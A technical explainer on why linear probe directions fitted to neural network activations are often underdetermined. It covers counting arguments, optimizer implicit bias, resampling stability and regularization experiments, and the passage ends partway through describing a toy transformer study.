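# Underdetermination of linear probe directions in neural network activations

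## Linear probes and how many directions can fit the same data

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal state of a neural network to predict a labelled property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, whether a photograph contains a dog, or what year a named person was born. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Probes take little compute to train and are a standard tool of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained networks. A probe has one weight for each number in the network's internal state, and people often read the resulting weight vector as the direction in which the network represents the property.

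Often the data do not single out one direction, although that reading assumes they do. Quite different weight vectors can fit the same labels about equally well, and which one a researcher gets then depends on things that have little to do with the network, such as which examples were in the sample or how long the optimizer ran. A probe direction is underdetermined when the data and the fitting criterion support several clearly different directions about equally well.

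### The probe and its direction

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers at each position (in a language model, at each word or piece of a word). That vector is the activation, h. Its length d often runs to thousands; it is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. A linear probe turns the activation into a score,

score = w·h + b,

where w is a vector of d weights and b is a single number, the bias. A classifier predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. The points with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane, the d-dimensional counterpart of a line on a sheet of paper, and w is perpendicular to it. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no decision, so for classification only the orientation of w matters. The probe direction is w scaled to length one: ŵ = w/‖w‖.

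Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of several image networks to measure how easily the classes could be linearly separated at each depth. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the probe's validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. They noted that the fitting problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima. Convexity does not guarantee a single best weight vector w, but this hardly mattered because they needed only the error rate. They also warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, which would make the measurement meaningless.

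Later work began to treat w itself as the concept's direction, and in 2018 Kim and colleagues named such weight vectors "concept activation vectors". For this use, it matters a good deal whether a different w would have fit the data equally well.

### Accuracy, angle and causal effect

Suppose two researchers fit probes for the same concept and arrive at weights w and v. They can compare how accurately the two probes classify fresh inputs. They can also measure the angle between the weight vectors, usually through the ordinary cosine similarity,

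cos(w, v) = w·v / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Or they can intervene, altering the activations along each direction while the model runs and recording how the output changes. That change is the causal effect of the direction.

Two interventions are common. Ablation removes the component of the activation along the direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) writes this as h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αŵ, where α sets the strength.

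These definitions do not require the three comparisons to agree. Accuracy depends on the scores, and the angle depends on the weights. The causal effect depends on what later layers compute from the activation, which the fitting procedure has no information about. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) therefore reports prediction error, angle and intervention outcomes separately for each probe.

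Accuracy only loosely constrains what a probe has learned, as an experiment in *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) illustrates. For each of 148 visual concepts, they trained an ordinary probe on ResNet-50 activations from 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that lacked the concept but that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those false positives as its positive class. Although the second probe was trained without any examples of the concept, it still detected the concept in held-out images with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine between the paired directions was 0.62, or about 52 degrees. *Probing the Probes* concludes that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. Some of the similarity is there by construction, since the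 second probe's positive images were selected using the ordinary probe's errors, and the seven-point gap in accuracy suggests that real examples do add something.

### Counting the fits

An exact linear fit to n labelled activations in d dimensions requires w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ for every example i, where tᵢ is +1 or −1. This is a system of n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations are independent as long as n is at most d + 1, so a solution exists for any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips. The solutions form an affine subspace of dimension d + 1 − n, which is 3,997 for 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

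A classifier is even less constrained, because each tᵢ can be any number with the correct sign. So even at n = d + 1, where each choice of targets has exactly one solution, the separating weight vectors fill a cone.

What happens with more examples than that? Thomas Cover answered the question in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let C(n, N) be the number of ways to label n points in N dimensions that some hyperplane through the origin can separate. Now add one point. If a separating hyperplane for the old points can pass through the new one, a slight nudge puts the new point on either side, so both labels are possible; otherwise only one is. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the labellings that allow both options number C(n, N − 1). Hence

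C(n + 1, N) = C(n, N) + C(n, N − 1),

and repeated substitution gives

C(n, N) = 2 · [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose N−1) ].

A bias term acts as one extra dimension, so N = d + 1 for an ordinary probe. The sum equals 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings, when n is at most N, and exactly half that when n = 2N. For d = 4,096, a probe can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194 such points. Perfect accuracy on a training set of a few thousand examples is therefore very weak evidence that the network represents anything.

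Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that with 100 training images per concept, logistic regression separated the training data perfectly for all 148 concepts. When d is much larger than n, a separating probe can also be computed directly. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) gives it as w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the examples and y holds the labels. This is the shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly.

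Real activations do not spread evenly over their d dimensions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report that their data has an effective dimensionality below 100, although the model's activations have 8,192 dimensions. The counting argument still holds because it depends on the points being independent, not on how far apart they are. But an exact fit may then have to rely on directions along which the activations hardly vary.

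### What decides which fit comes out

The software still returns a single w. For a regression with squared error, a penalty on the size of the weights makes the solution unique, but the solution then depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, the solution depends on where gradient descent starts. Each step changes w by a weighted sum of the training activations, so any part of the initial w that is perpendicular to all of them never changes. A run that starts from zero therefore ends at the shortest exact fit, while a run that starts with a nonzero perpendicular part ends at a different one.

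Logistic regression, the usual choice for classification, has no minimum loss on separable data, because once w separates the classes, making w longer always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without bound, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that only the direction they approach is meaningful.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) identified that direction in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved that unregularized logistic regression, trained by gradient descent with small enough steps, tends to the maximum-margin direction, the one whose hyperplane stays as far as possible from the closest examples. (If the bias is trained as a weight on a constant input, its square counts towards the length that the maximum-margin solution minimizes, which shifts the direction slightly.) Because the loss has an exponential tail, once the scores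 are large, examples far from the hyperplane contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the few closest ones determine the direction of w. That direction therefore depends heavily on which examples happened to be in the sample.

In the limit the starting point drops out, but the limit is a long way off. After t steps the weights have the form

w(t) = m · log t + remainder,

where m is the maximum-margin vector and the remainder, for almost every dataset, stays bounded. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles log t, so it roughly halves the share of the remainder in the direction. The loss meanwhile falls like 1/t. It will look converged long before the direction has settled, and training accuracy, already at 100%, gives no hint that anything is still moving.

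The direction a linear classifier converges to also depends on the optimizer. Adam, the most widely used optimizer in deep learning, rescales the step for each coordinate by the size of its recent gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam also tends to a margin-maximizing direction, but with the size of w measured by its largest absolute weight instead of its Euclidean length. The direction can change with the batch size too. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) trained a linear classifier on 10 random points in 50 dimensions. Adam on the full dataset converged to the direction that maximizes the largest-weight margin, while Adam on one example at a time converged to a different direction, closer to the one that maximizes the Euclidean margin.

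Those results leave out the small constant ε that practical versions of Adam add to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, include ε in their analysis of full-batch training. With small ε, the classifier first comes close to the largest-weight solution and only much later turns towards the Euclidean one. If the step size decays as 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble those of plain gradient descent after on the order of (log 1/ε)² steps, but the number of steps needed to reach a given Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. The default ε in PyTorch, a common software library, is 10⁻⁸. Which of the two directions a researcher labels with the concept can therefore depend on when they stop training.

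Preprocessing also affects the direction, though papers tend to mention it only in passing, if at all. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that the maximum-margin classifier favours features along which the activations vary a lot. Whitening the data first (removing correlations and rescaling to equal variance) therefore changes the direction. Jiang notes an opposite effect from standardizing the features. Converting the fitted weights back to the original space requires dividing each one by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary.

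A penalty on the weights has a similar effect. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that, as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the probe's direction approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin direction if the penalty is on squared weights, or the L1 maximum-margin direction if it is on absolute weights. A penalty of ordinary size generally gives neither direction.

### Two copies of one concept

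Jiang gives an example with two coordinates. Let y be +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and suppose the activation is h = (y, y). The weights (1, 0) classify every input correctly, and so do the orthogonal weights (0, 1). In fact, any weights (a, c) with a + c > 0 classify every input correctly. These include (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of −0.8 and so point in mostly opposite directions.

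Each rule from the previous section selects a direction here, but its selection is not evidence about the network. The shortest exact fit and the maximum-margin direction both give equal weights, (½, ½) before scaling. Gradient descent on the least-squares loss, started at (3, −3), ends at (3.5, −2.5), which fits the data equally well.

Ablating the direction (1, 0) changes the activation to (0, y). The original probe is now useless, but a new probe fitted to the altered activations is perfect again. The model's performance on the task collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second. So two probes with identical accuracy can have entirely different causal effects, and no quantity computed from h and y alone can distinguish them.

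### A coordinate that barely varies

Different directions can also fit the same data when no coordinate duplicates another. Suppose there are three independent coordinates with mean zero. The first carries the concept, with the label given by its sign, and has standard deviation 1. The second and third are unrelated to the label and have standard deviations 1 and 0.001, respectively.

Probes with weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 10) give nearly the same scores, although their directions would usually be read as nearly unrelated. The cosine between them is 1/√101, about 0.0995, which is an angle of about 84 degrees. The scores differ only by ten times the third coordinate, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the two probes disagree on about 3 inputs in 1,000, all of them very near the boundary.

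Interventions magnify the difference further. Suppose the network uses only the first coordinate. Steering by one unit along (1, 0, 0) moves that coordinate by 1. Steering by one unit along the tilted direction moves it by only about 0.1 and moves the third coordinate by nearly 1, which is about a thousand times its normal spread and puts the activation where the network's behavior is unknown. Ablating the tilted direction removes only about 1% of the first coordinate. It also adds a small negative copy of the concept to the third coordinate, which did not carry the concept before. Someone who saw only the ablation result might conclude that the network does not need the concept.

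### A cosine that weighs directions by variance

The ordinary cosine treats all d coordinates alike, whether or not the activations vary along them. Ying and colleagues use an alternative, the covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cosΣ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / ( √(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on some dataset. This is a familiar quantity. The covariance between the scores w·h + b and v·h + c is wᵀΣv, because the constants drop out, and the variances of the scores are wᵀΣw and vᵀΣv. The fraction is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset.

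In the two-copy example, the covariance-weighted cosine of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is exactly 1, while the ordinary cosine is 0. For the tilted pair, the two values are 0.99995 and about 0.1. The covariance-weighted cosine measures how similarly two probes behave as detectors on these data, and it may differ on other data because Σ is different. It does not measure whether the two directions have similar causal effects, since it is 1 in the two-copy example even though the network may use only one of the copies.

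Statisticians knew about this pattern long before anyone probed a neural network. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* calls it the "flat maximum" effect, in which weights quite far from the optimum often predict nearly as well, especially when the predictors are strongly correlated. Suppose 100 coordinates each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.9. The directions of a probe that uses one coordinate and a probe that averages all 100 have an ordinary cosine of 0.1, again about 84 degrees, but the two probes' scores correlate at 0.95.

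### How much agreement chance produces

A cosine of 0.1 between two probes with near-identical scores is easier to interpret when compared with the cosine between two unrelated directions. If we take one direction as the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the full distribution of the angle, which in high dimensions is close to a normal curve centred on 90 degrees.

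At d = 4,096, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than one degree either side of a right angle. Two probes with a cosine of 0.2 are therefore about 13 standard deviations from chance, but they are still 78 degrees apart. Similarity far above chance doesn't show that two probes have the same direction.

The figure of 0.016 also holds only if every direction is equally likely, which is probably not true of probes. If a fitting method keeps directions within the 100 or so dimensions where activations vary most, unrelated probes will typically have cosines nearer 1/√100 = 0.1. Fitting probes to shuffled labels with the same method would give a safer baseline than the formula.

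### Too little data, or the wrong kind

For squared error, one formula covers both worked examples. If w is the best-fitting weight vector, changing it to w + u and refitting the bias raises the mean squared error by exactly uᵀΣu, the variance of the scores that u alone would produce. Moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the two-copy example leaves the error unchanged, and adding 10 to the weight on the quiet coordinate raises it by 0.0001. The weights whose error is within a small tolerance of the minimum form an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where the activations vary least.

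With n examples, the sample covariance matrix has at least d + 1 − n directions of zero variance, the same number that counting equations gives. The probe's weights along these directions are undetermined only because data are scarce. Each new example in general position removes one such direction, until none remain at n = d + 1. Coordinates with small but nonzero variance need more data. In a least-squares probe, sampling noise gives an irrelevant coordinate a weight whose typical size is proportional to 1/(σ√n), where σ is that coordinate's standard deviation. With σ = 0.001 and label noise of standard deviation 1, the typical weight is 10 at ten thousand examples and still 1 at a million. The 84-degree tilt is therefore about what to expect from an unpenalized fit to ten thousand noisy examples. More data would eventually correct it, but few probing studies have a million labelled examples.

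More data of the same kind can't determine how a probe should weight the two copies, because the direction in which they differ has zero variance in the whole population of inputs. Exact copies are an idealization. If each copy has a little independent noise, say with standard deviation 0.1, there is a unique best probe, which by symmetry weights the two equally. If the network uses only one copy, this probe lies 45 degrees from it. A probe on either copy alone classifies almost as well.

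A unique solution can therefore still be wrong. Emneby and colleagues had 8,000 examples for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, enough to make their least-squares probe unique, but interventions along it barely changed the model's output. To tell two copies apart, a researcher must find inputs on which they differ, or alter one inside the running model and see whether the output changes.

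## Refitting a probe with a new sample or seed

The most direct way to test whether the data determine a probe direction is to fit the probe again and measure the angle between the two directions. The second fit can use a new sample, or it can keep the same examples and change only the random seed, which sets the optimizer's starting weights and the order in which it visits the data. A large angle means that the first direction depended partly on the choice of sample or seed.

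### Where a new seed should change nothing

For logistic regression with a fixed penalty on squared weights and fixed data, the seed should not matter. The loss is strictly convex, so if two different settings of the weights tied for the lowest loss, the point midway between them would have a lower loss still. There is therefore exactly one optimum, and an optimizer that runs to completion reaches it from any start. If two fits with the same penalty disagree, either they used different examples (a new sample, or a new split into training and test data) or at least one optimizer stopped too soon.

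In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) probed a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they varied the seed used to initialize the probe, the curves describing the probe's variability nearly overlapped.

The guarantee doesn't hold without the penalty, because the influence of the starting weights fades very slowly on separable data. It also doesn't cover non-convex objectives, such as those of some probes trained without labels to detect truth, where different seeds can lead to different optima.

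### Drawing new random examples

A concept activation vector is the direction of a probe that separates examples of a concept from randomly drawn inputs. To find the direction for "striped", a researcher collects images of striped things and draws other images at random from the network's training set. The vector points towards the striped side of the probe's boundary.

Labelled concept images are scarce. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50. Random images are easy to get, so people usually keep the concept images fixed and draw new random ones, and each draw gives a somewhat different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau asked how fast this variation shrinks as the number of random images, N, grows and the number of concept images, n, stays the same.

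Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. Let β_N be the probe's weight vector with N random examples and β_∞ the vector it approaches. Then

√N · (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ),

where Σ is a fixed covariance matrix. With a further technical condition, the covariance of β_N is approximately Σ/N. Ten times as many random examples therefore cut the variance by a factor of ten and the typical deviation by a factor of about three. This is the usual rate in statistics, but the usual proofs let both classes grow, whereas here one class stays at n examples while the other grows without limit.

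The theorem assumes that the random activations surround the concept's mean on all sides and rarely take extreme values. It also assumes that β_N converges to a fixed vector, so it establishes only how fast β_N converges. The evidence that β_N does converge comes from the experiments.

The proof contains another useful result, an equation for the limit. If x̄ is the mean activation of the concept examples and λ the strength of the penalty, the equation rearranges to

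β_∞ = (n/λ) · (x̄ − z̃),

where z̃ is a weighted average of the random activations, with weights proportional to exp(β_∞·z). The limit is thus a kind of difference of means in which random examples that look like the concept count for more. The concept examples enter only through their number and their mean. A different set of striped images, with a different mean, leads to a different limit, and no quantity of random images can correct for that. Wenkmann and Garreau did vary the number of concept examples in a separate experiment, and the direction became steadier as the number rose. They warn that a larger concept set can still represent the concept badly.

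The formula is exact for an ordinary difference of means, whose total variance, summed over coordinates, equals the total variance of the random activations divided by N.

The experiments covered image, text, tabular and image-text models. At each N from 10 to 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 vectors, each from a separate draw, and summed the variances of the coordinates. They repeated this procedure ten times and fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the results, where b would be zero if the variance decayed purely as 1/N. The curves below are for the second main stage of ResNet-50, averaged over the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". The last two columns give each curve's value at N = 10 and N = 300.

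| Method | Fitted total variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss (linear support vector machine) | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Using 30 times as many random images reduces the variance about 21-fold for the difference of means, but only 7-fold for logistic regression and by little more than a third for the hinge loss. Wenkmann and Garreau summarize the variance as decaying roughly as 1/N for all the methods. That seems to overstate the decay for the hinge loss, the default in the original software for concept activation vectors, because most of its variance comes from the constant b. Part of the constant may come from the optimizer. The software fits the hinge loss by stochastic gradient descent, which visits examples in random order, and adding examples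 need not remove that noise.

For unit vectors, the mean cosine between two independent fits equals one minus the total variance. If the table describes unit vectors, which its values permit, the mean cosine for logistic regression rises from about 0.13 at N = 10 to 0.87 at N = 300. For the hinge loss, it would still be only 0.5 at N = 300, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

### A steady direction can leave an unsteady score

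People mostly compute concept activation vectors to obtain a further number, the TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues introduced along with the vectors. For an input x and an output class such as "zebra", the sensitivity is

S(x) = g(x)·v,

where v is the concept activation vector and g(x) is the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the activation. S(x) is the rate at which the output changes when one starts to steer along v, so it measures a causal effect for very small steps. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means that the striped direction almost always pushes towards "zebra", and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

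Because S(x) is linear in v, its variance also falls as 1/N, but the score's variance often does not, because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If an image's sensitivity to the limiting direction is exactly zero, its measured sensitivity at any finite N is noise centred on zero. The noise shrinks as N grows, but its sign remains equally likely to be positive or negative. These random signs would average out over many images if they were independent, but every image shares the same v, so the signs can all be the same. Images with a sensitivity close to zero behave similarly until the noise becomes smaller than the sensitivity.

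Wenkmann and Garreau use this to explain a plateau they had not expected. For the ResNet-50 stage in the table, the fitted curve for the score's variance under logistic regression implies a standard deviation of 0.07 at N = 10 and 0.04 at N = 300. In one layer of a BERT-based sentiment classifier, the standard deviation falls only from 0.24 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people who each used 300 random texts could easily report scores of 0.5 and 0.7 for the same concept in the same network.

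Kim and colleagues recommended averaging the score over several runs. The analysis supports this, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise splitting a fixed stock of random examples into several moderately sized sets when the goal is a stable score. When the goal is a stable direction, such as for steering, they advise using all the examples for one difference of means. Splitting the examples makes each run's vector noisier, so the average score can converge to a value that differs from the score of the limiting direction.

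### Resampling 64 examples

For many concepts, a researcher has only a few dozen examples of each class. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports both the stability and the accuracy of probes fitted to samples this small. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations. The concepts were the six "foundations" of a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

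Each foundation had 32 training pairs of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one, so each probe had 64 examples to fit 2,049 parameters. If the activations are in general position, the parameter settings that exactly fit any fixed set of targets form a 1,985-dimensional space. Training used Adam for 50 epochs with no regularization penalty.

Reblitz-Richardson tested the directions with a bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error when no second sample is available. One draws 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. One then fits a new probe and takes the cosine between its direction and the one from the full data. The study did this 200 times for every foundation at every layer and called a direction stable if the mean cosine exceeded 0.8. The results for the first and last layers were:

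| Foundation | First layer: accuracy | First layer: mean cosine | Last layer: accuracy | Last layer: mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.000 | 0.740 | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| Fairness | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.938 | 0.826 |
| Liberty | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 0.803 |
| Loyalty | 0.938 | 0.761 | 0.938 | 0.847 |
| Authority | 1.000 | 0.780 | 1.000 | 0.838 |
| Sanctity | 0.938 | 0.793 | 0.938 | 0.852 |

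Over all layers, the mean cosines ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 (42 to 32 degrees) and the accuracies from 0.875 to 1. Accuracy did not rise with the cosine. Care in the first layer had the lowest mean cosine in the study and perfect accuracy, while sanctity in the last layer had the highest mean cosine and one error. However, accuracy is a coarse measure here because each test set had only 16 examples. One error lowers accuracy by about six percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to about 0.79.

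A cosine of 0.8 between the original direction and one refit on a resample is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The resample contains on average about 20 distinct pairs, all from the original 32, so the new direction inherits much of the old one's error.

A difference of means shows the size of the problem. Let S be the squared length of the true difference between the classes and E the typical squared length of the sampling error. In many dimensions the errors of two independent samples are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the true difference, so the two directions have a cosine of about S/(S + E). A bootstrap resample keeps the original error and adds a second one of about the same size. Its cosine with the original direction is therefore about

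c = √( (S + E) / (S + 2E) ).

If there is no true difference, S is zero but c is still 0.71. The shortest exact fit has an even higher bootstrap cosine on pure noise. It ignores repeated examples, so when the examples are nearly orthogonal, the cosine is about √(20.4/32), or 0.80. A direction fitted to pure noise can therefore have a cosine right at the threshold.

The moral probes learned a real signal, since they classify unseen sentences almost perfectly, but the bootstrap cosine greatly overstates how well probes fitted to two separate samples would agree. Eliminating S and E from the formulas for the difference of means shows that a bootstrap cosine of c corresponds to a cosine of 2 − 1/c² between independent samples. Thus 0.74 becomes 0.17, 0.80 becomes 0.44 and 0.85 becomes 0.62. Logistic probes trained with Adam may follow a somewhat different curve. Bootstrapping with shuffled labels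 would give the right baseline for them, and fitting two probes to separate sets of pairs would measure the agreement directly.

So the threshold can rank directions by how much they depend on individual pairs, and it can flag the early layers as less stable, which is how Reblitz-Richardson mainly uses it. It can't show that a fresh set of sentences would give nearly the same direction. This limit affects the study's main finding, about the angles between the six foundations' directions (mean cosine 0.26 at layer 7). Independent sampling errors push such angles towards 90 degrees, so the underlying directions may be more alike than the measured ones.

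The bootstrap also holds fixed everything that the 32 pairs have in common. Difference-of-means directions computed from the same sentences had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.72 with the probe directions. In a larger model, difference-of-means directions from an independently written set of moral vignettes had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21 with those from the original sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson measured the mean cosine between the six directions at 37 checkpoints saved during the model's training. In a first run, with unseeded probes and several restarts, the values jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at every 5,000th training step. These jumps, which could easily have been mistaken for changes in the model, vanished when the probe seed was fixed, while the accuracy curve stayed the same. The seed probably affected the directions through the probe's starting weights, since an unpenalized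 probe trained for 50 epochs still depends partly on them.

The study includes preliminary causal tests in the larger model. Ablating a foundation's direction disturbed continuations about that foundation more than those about other foundations, and steering along the direction had a larger effect at higher strengths. Reblitz-Richardson notes that these tests lack a comparison with random directions. The tests also don't compare refitted directions, so it remains open whether two resampled probes for "care" would have the same effect on the model.

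### Different starting weights on frozen embeddings

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, isolated the effect of a linear classifier's initial weights. They froze pretrained image, text and image-text networks and stored each input's embedding, the activation at the network's output end. They then trained several linear classifiers on the same embeddings, varying only the initial weights and keeping the data, loss, optimizer and settings the same. They trained with Adam for at most 100 epochs, with early stopping based on validation accuracy.

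Besides accuracy, they measured what they call counterfactual success, the fraction of inputs for which a search flips the predicted label. The search starts at the input's embedding and takes small steps that raise the score of the classifier's second-ranked label. It has a limited number of steps and must stay within a fixed distance of the starting point.

In 22 of the 23 combinations of dataset and network tested, the most and least accurate classifiers were at most 3 percentage points apart. The range in counterfactual success was between 6 and 59 points, with a median of 22. For film reviews embedded by BERT, accuracy was the same to two decimal places, but counterfactual success varied by 33 points. In the remaining combination, chest X-rays embedded by the image model DINOv2, accuracy varied by 14 points.

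Gemou and colleagues report how each classifier deviated from a linear support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier, trained on the same embeddings. They do not report the angles between the classifiers themselves, so their results don't establish that the classifiers pointed in very different directions. Classifiers that differed more from the support vector machine, in angle or in average margin, generally had lower counterfactual success and needed larger moves to flip a label. These are rank correlations, so they don't show how large the angles were. The correlation of −0.97 on images of handwritten digits is between counterfactual success and the difference in margin, not the angle.

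Counterfactual success can also differ between classifiers even when the angle between them is zero. Each step of the search equals a constant times the weight vector of the target class, so shorter weights produce shorter steps, and the search may run out of steps before it reaches the boundary. A change in the bias also moves the boundary without rotating it. The experiment does not measure the causal effect of a direction on the frozen network, because a label counts as flipped when the added classifier's decision changes, regardless of the network's own output.

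The study shows that seeds can matter for a convex problem when training ends early. Its default classifier is regularized, and a regularized fit on fixed embeddings has one optimum, so the variation between seeds must come from runs that stopped before reaching it. Stopping too early is likely when the stopping rule uses validation accuracy, because accuracy can level off before the direction stops changing.

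### Stable and wrong

Even if a penalty, a fully converged optimizer and plenty of data make every refit give the same direction, that direction may still reflect something other than the concept. When all the examples come from one source, the direction also reflects whatever accompanies the concept in that source. If most photographs of horses contain grass, the difference between the average horse photograph and the average random photograph includes the difference in grass. Adding more photographs from the same source makes the estimate of that component more precise but does not remove the component.

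Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, whose probes could detect concepts from false positives alone, also measured how much ordinary probes depend on what usually appears alongside a concept. They replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that lacked the concept. Logistic probes scored 82.9% on the unaltered images and 55.1% on the altered ones, where guessing would give 50%. Over five repeats, the standard deviations were only 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively. A researcher who checked only that accuracy on the unaltered images was high and repeatable would therefore have missed the probes' dependence on backgrounds. Steady accuracy does not prove that the five probe directions agreed, and the researchers did not report cosines between repeats.

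The unnatural look of pasted backgrounds might confuse any probe, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. In the same study, probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%, so the altered images still contained usable evidence of the object. Those probes were much less accurate than the others on ordinary photographs, so choosing between the two methods by accuracy on those photographs would have favoured the one that relied more on the background.

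Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means because it gives the steadiest direction for a given amount of computing. But in the test with new backgrounds it had the lowest accuracy of all the methods, 53.5%, although logistic regression was less than two points better. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that its accuracy on ordinary images did not improve with more training data, and they attribute this to the averaging. If a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one example without it barely moves the mean, while a classifier can adjust its boundary to accommodate it. The mean is steady for the same reason, since no single example has much influence on it.

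## Changing the regularization: birth years in Llama-2-7B and a toy transformer

Even when a penalty makes a probe's direction unique, researchers still have to choose the penalty's strength. Emneby and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in two networks. They fitted linear regressions to the same activations with penalties from zero upwards, measured how well each probe decoded its target, and intervened along each probe's direction to check whether the network's output changed as expected. The probes without a penalty decoded best, but interventions along their directions had almost no effect.

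### Why quiet components get large weights

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on squared weights. After subtracting the means from the activations h and the target f, it minimizes

Σⱼ (w·hⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where j runs over the n examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 it is ordinary least squares.

The solution is simplest along the principal components of the activations, which are orthogonal directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. Without correlations, the squared error has no cross terms between the weights, so each weight has its own small minimization problem. If example j has coordinate zⱼ on some component, the weight w on that component minimizes

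Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ, and dividing by n gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the sample covariance between the coordinate and the target, and σ² is the variance of the coordinate.

A component unrelated to the target has zero true covariance with it, but the covariance measured in a sample of n examples is typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without bound as σ shrinks. This effect tilted the probe in the earlier example with the quiet coordinate. With a penalty, the divisor cannot fall below λ/n, so the weight is at most about σσ_f√n/λ, which goes to zero as σ does.

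In the Llama experiment, n was 8,000, the target had standard deviation 1, and the best penalty was λ = 10,000, so λ/n was 1.25. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 would typically get a weight of about 1.1 without the penalty and 0.00009 with it. With the penalty, an irrelevant component of any standard deviation would typically get a weight of no more than 0.005.

As λ grows very large, σ² becomes negligible and each weight becomes proportional to the covariance, so the probe doesn't simply turn towards the directions that vary most. In Llama, the ridge direction that worked best for interventions had a variance of 3.83 and had little weight on the top principal component, whose variance was 25,570.

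The derivation shows how an unpenalized probe can go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that adding a penalty fixes the problem. The penalty would suppress a low-variance component even if the network used it. We need experiments to find out whether ridge directions have the right causal effects.

### Two networks with known answers

To judge an intervention, we need to know what the output should have been. For the toy network, we can know this exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional activations on strings made from three symbols, generated by a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that belongs to the resulting state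 with probability 0.85, and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

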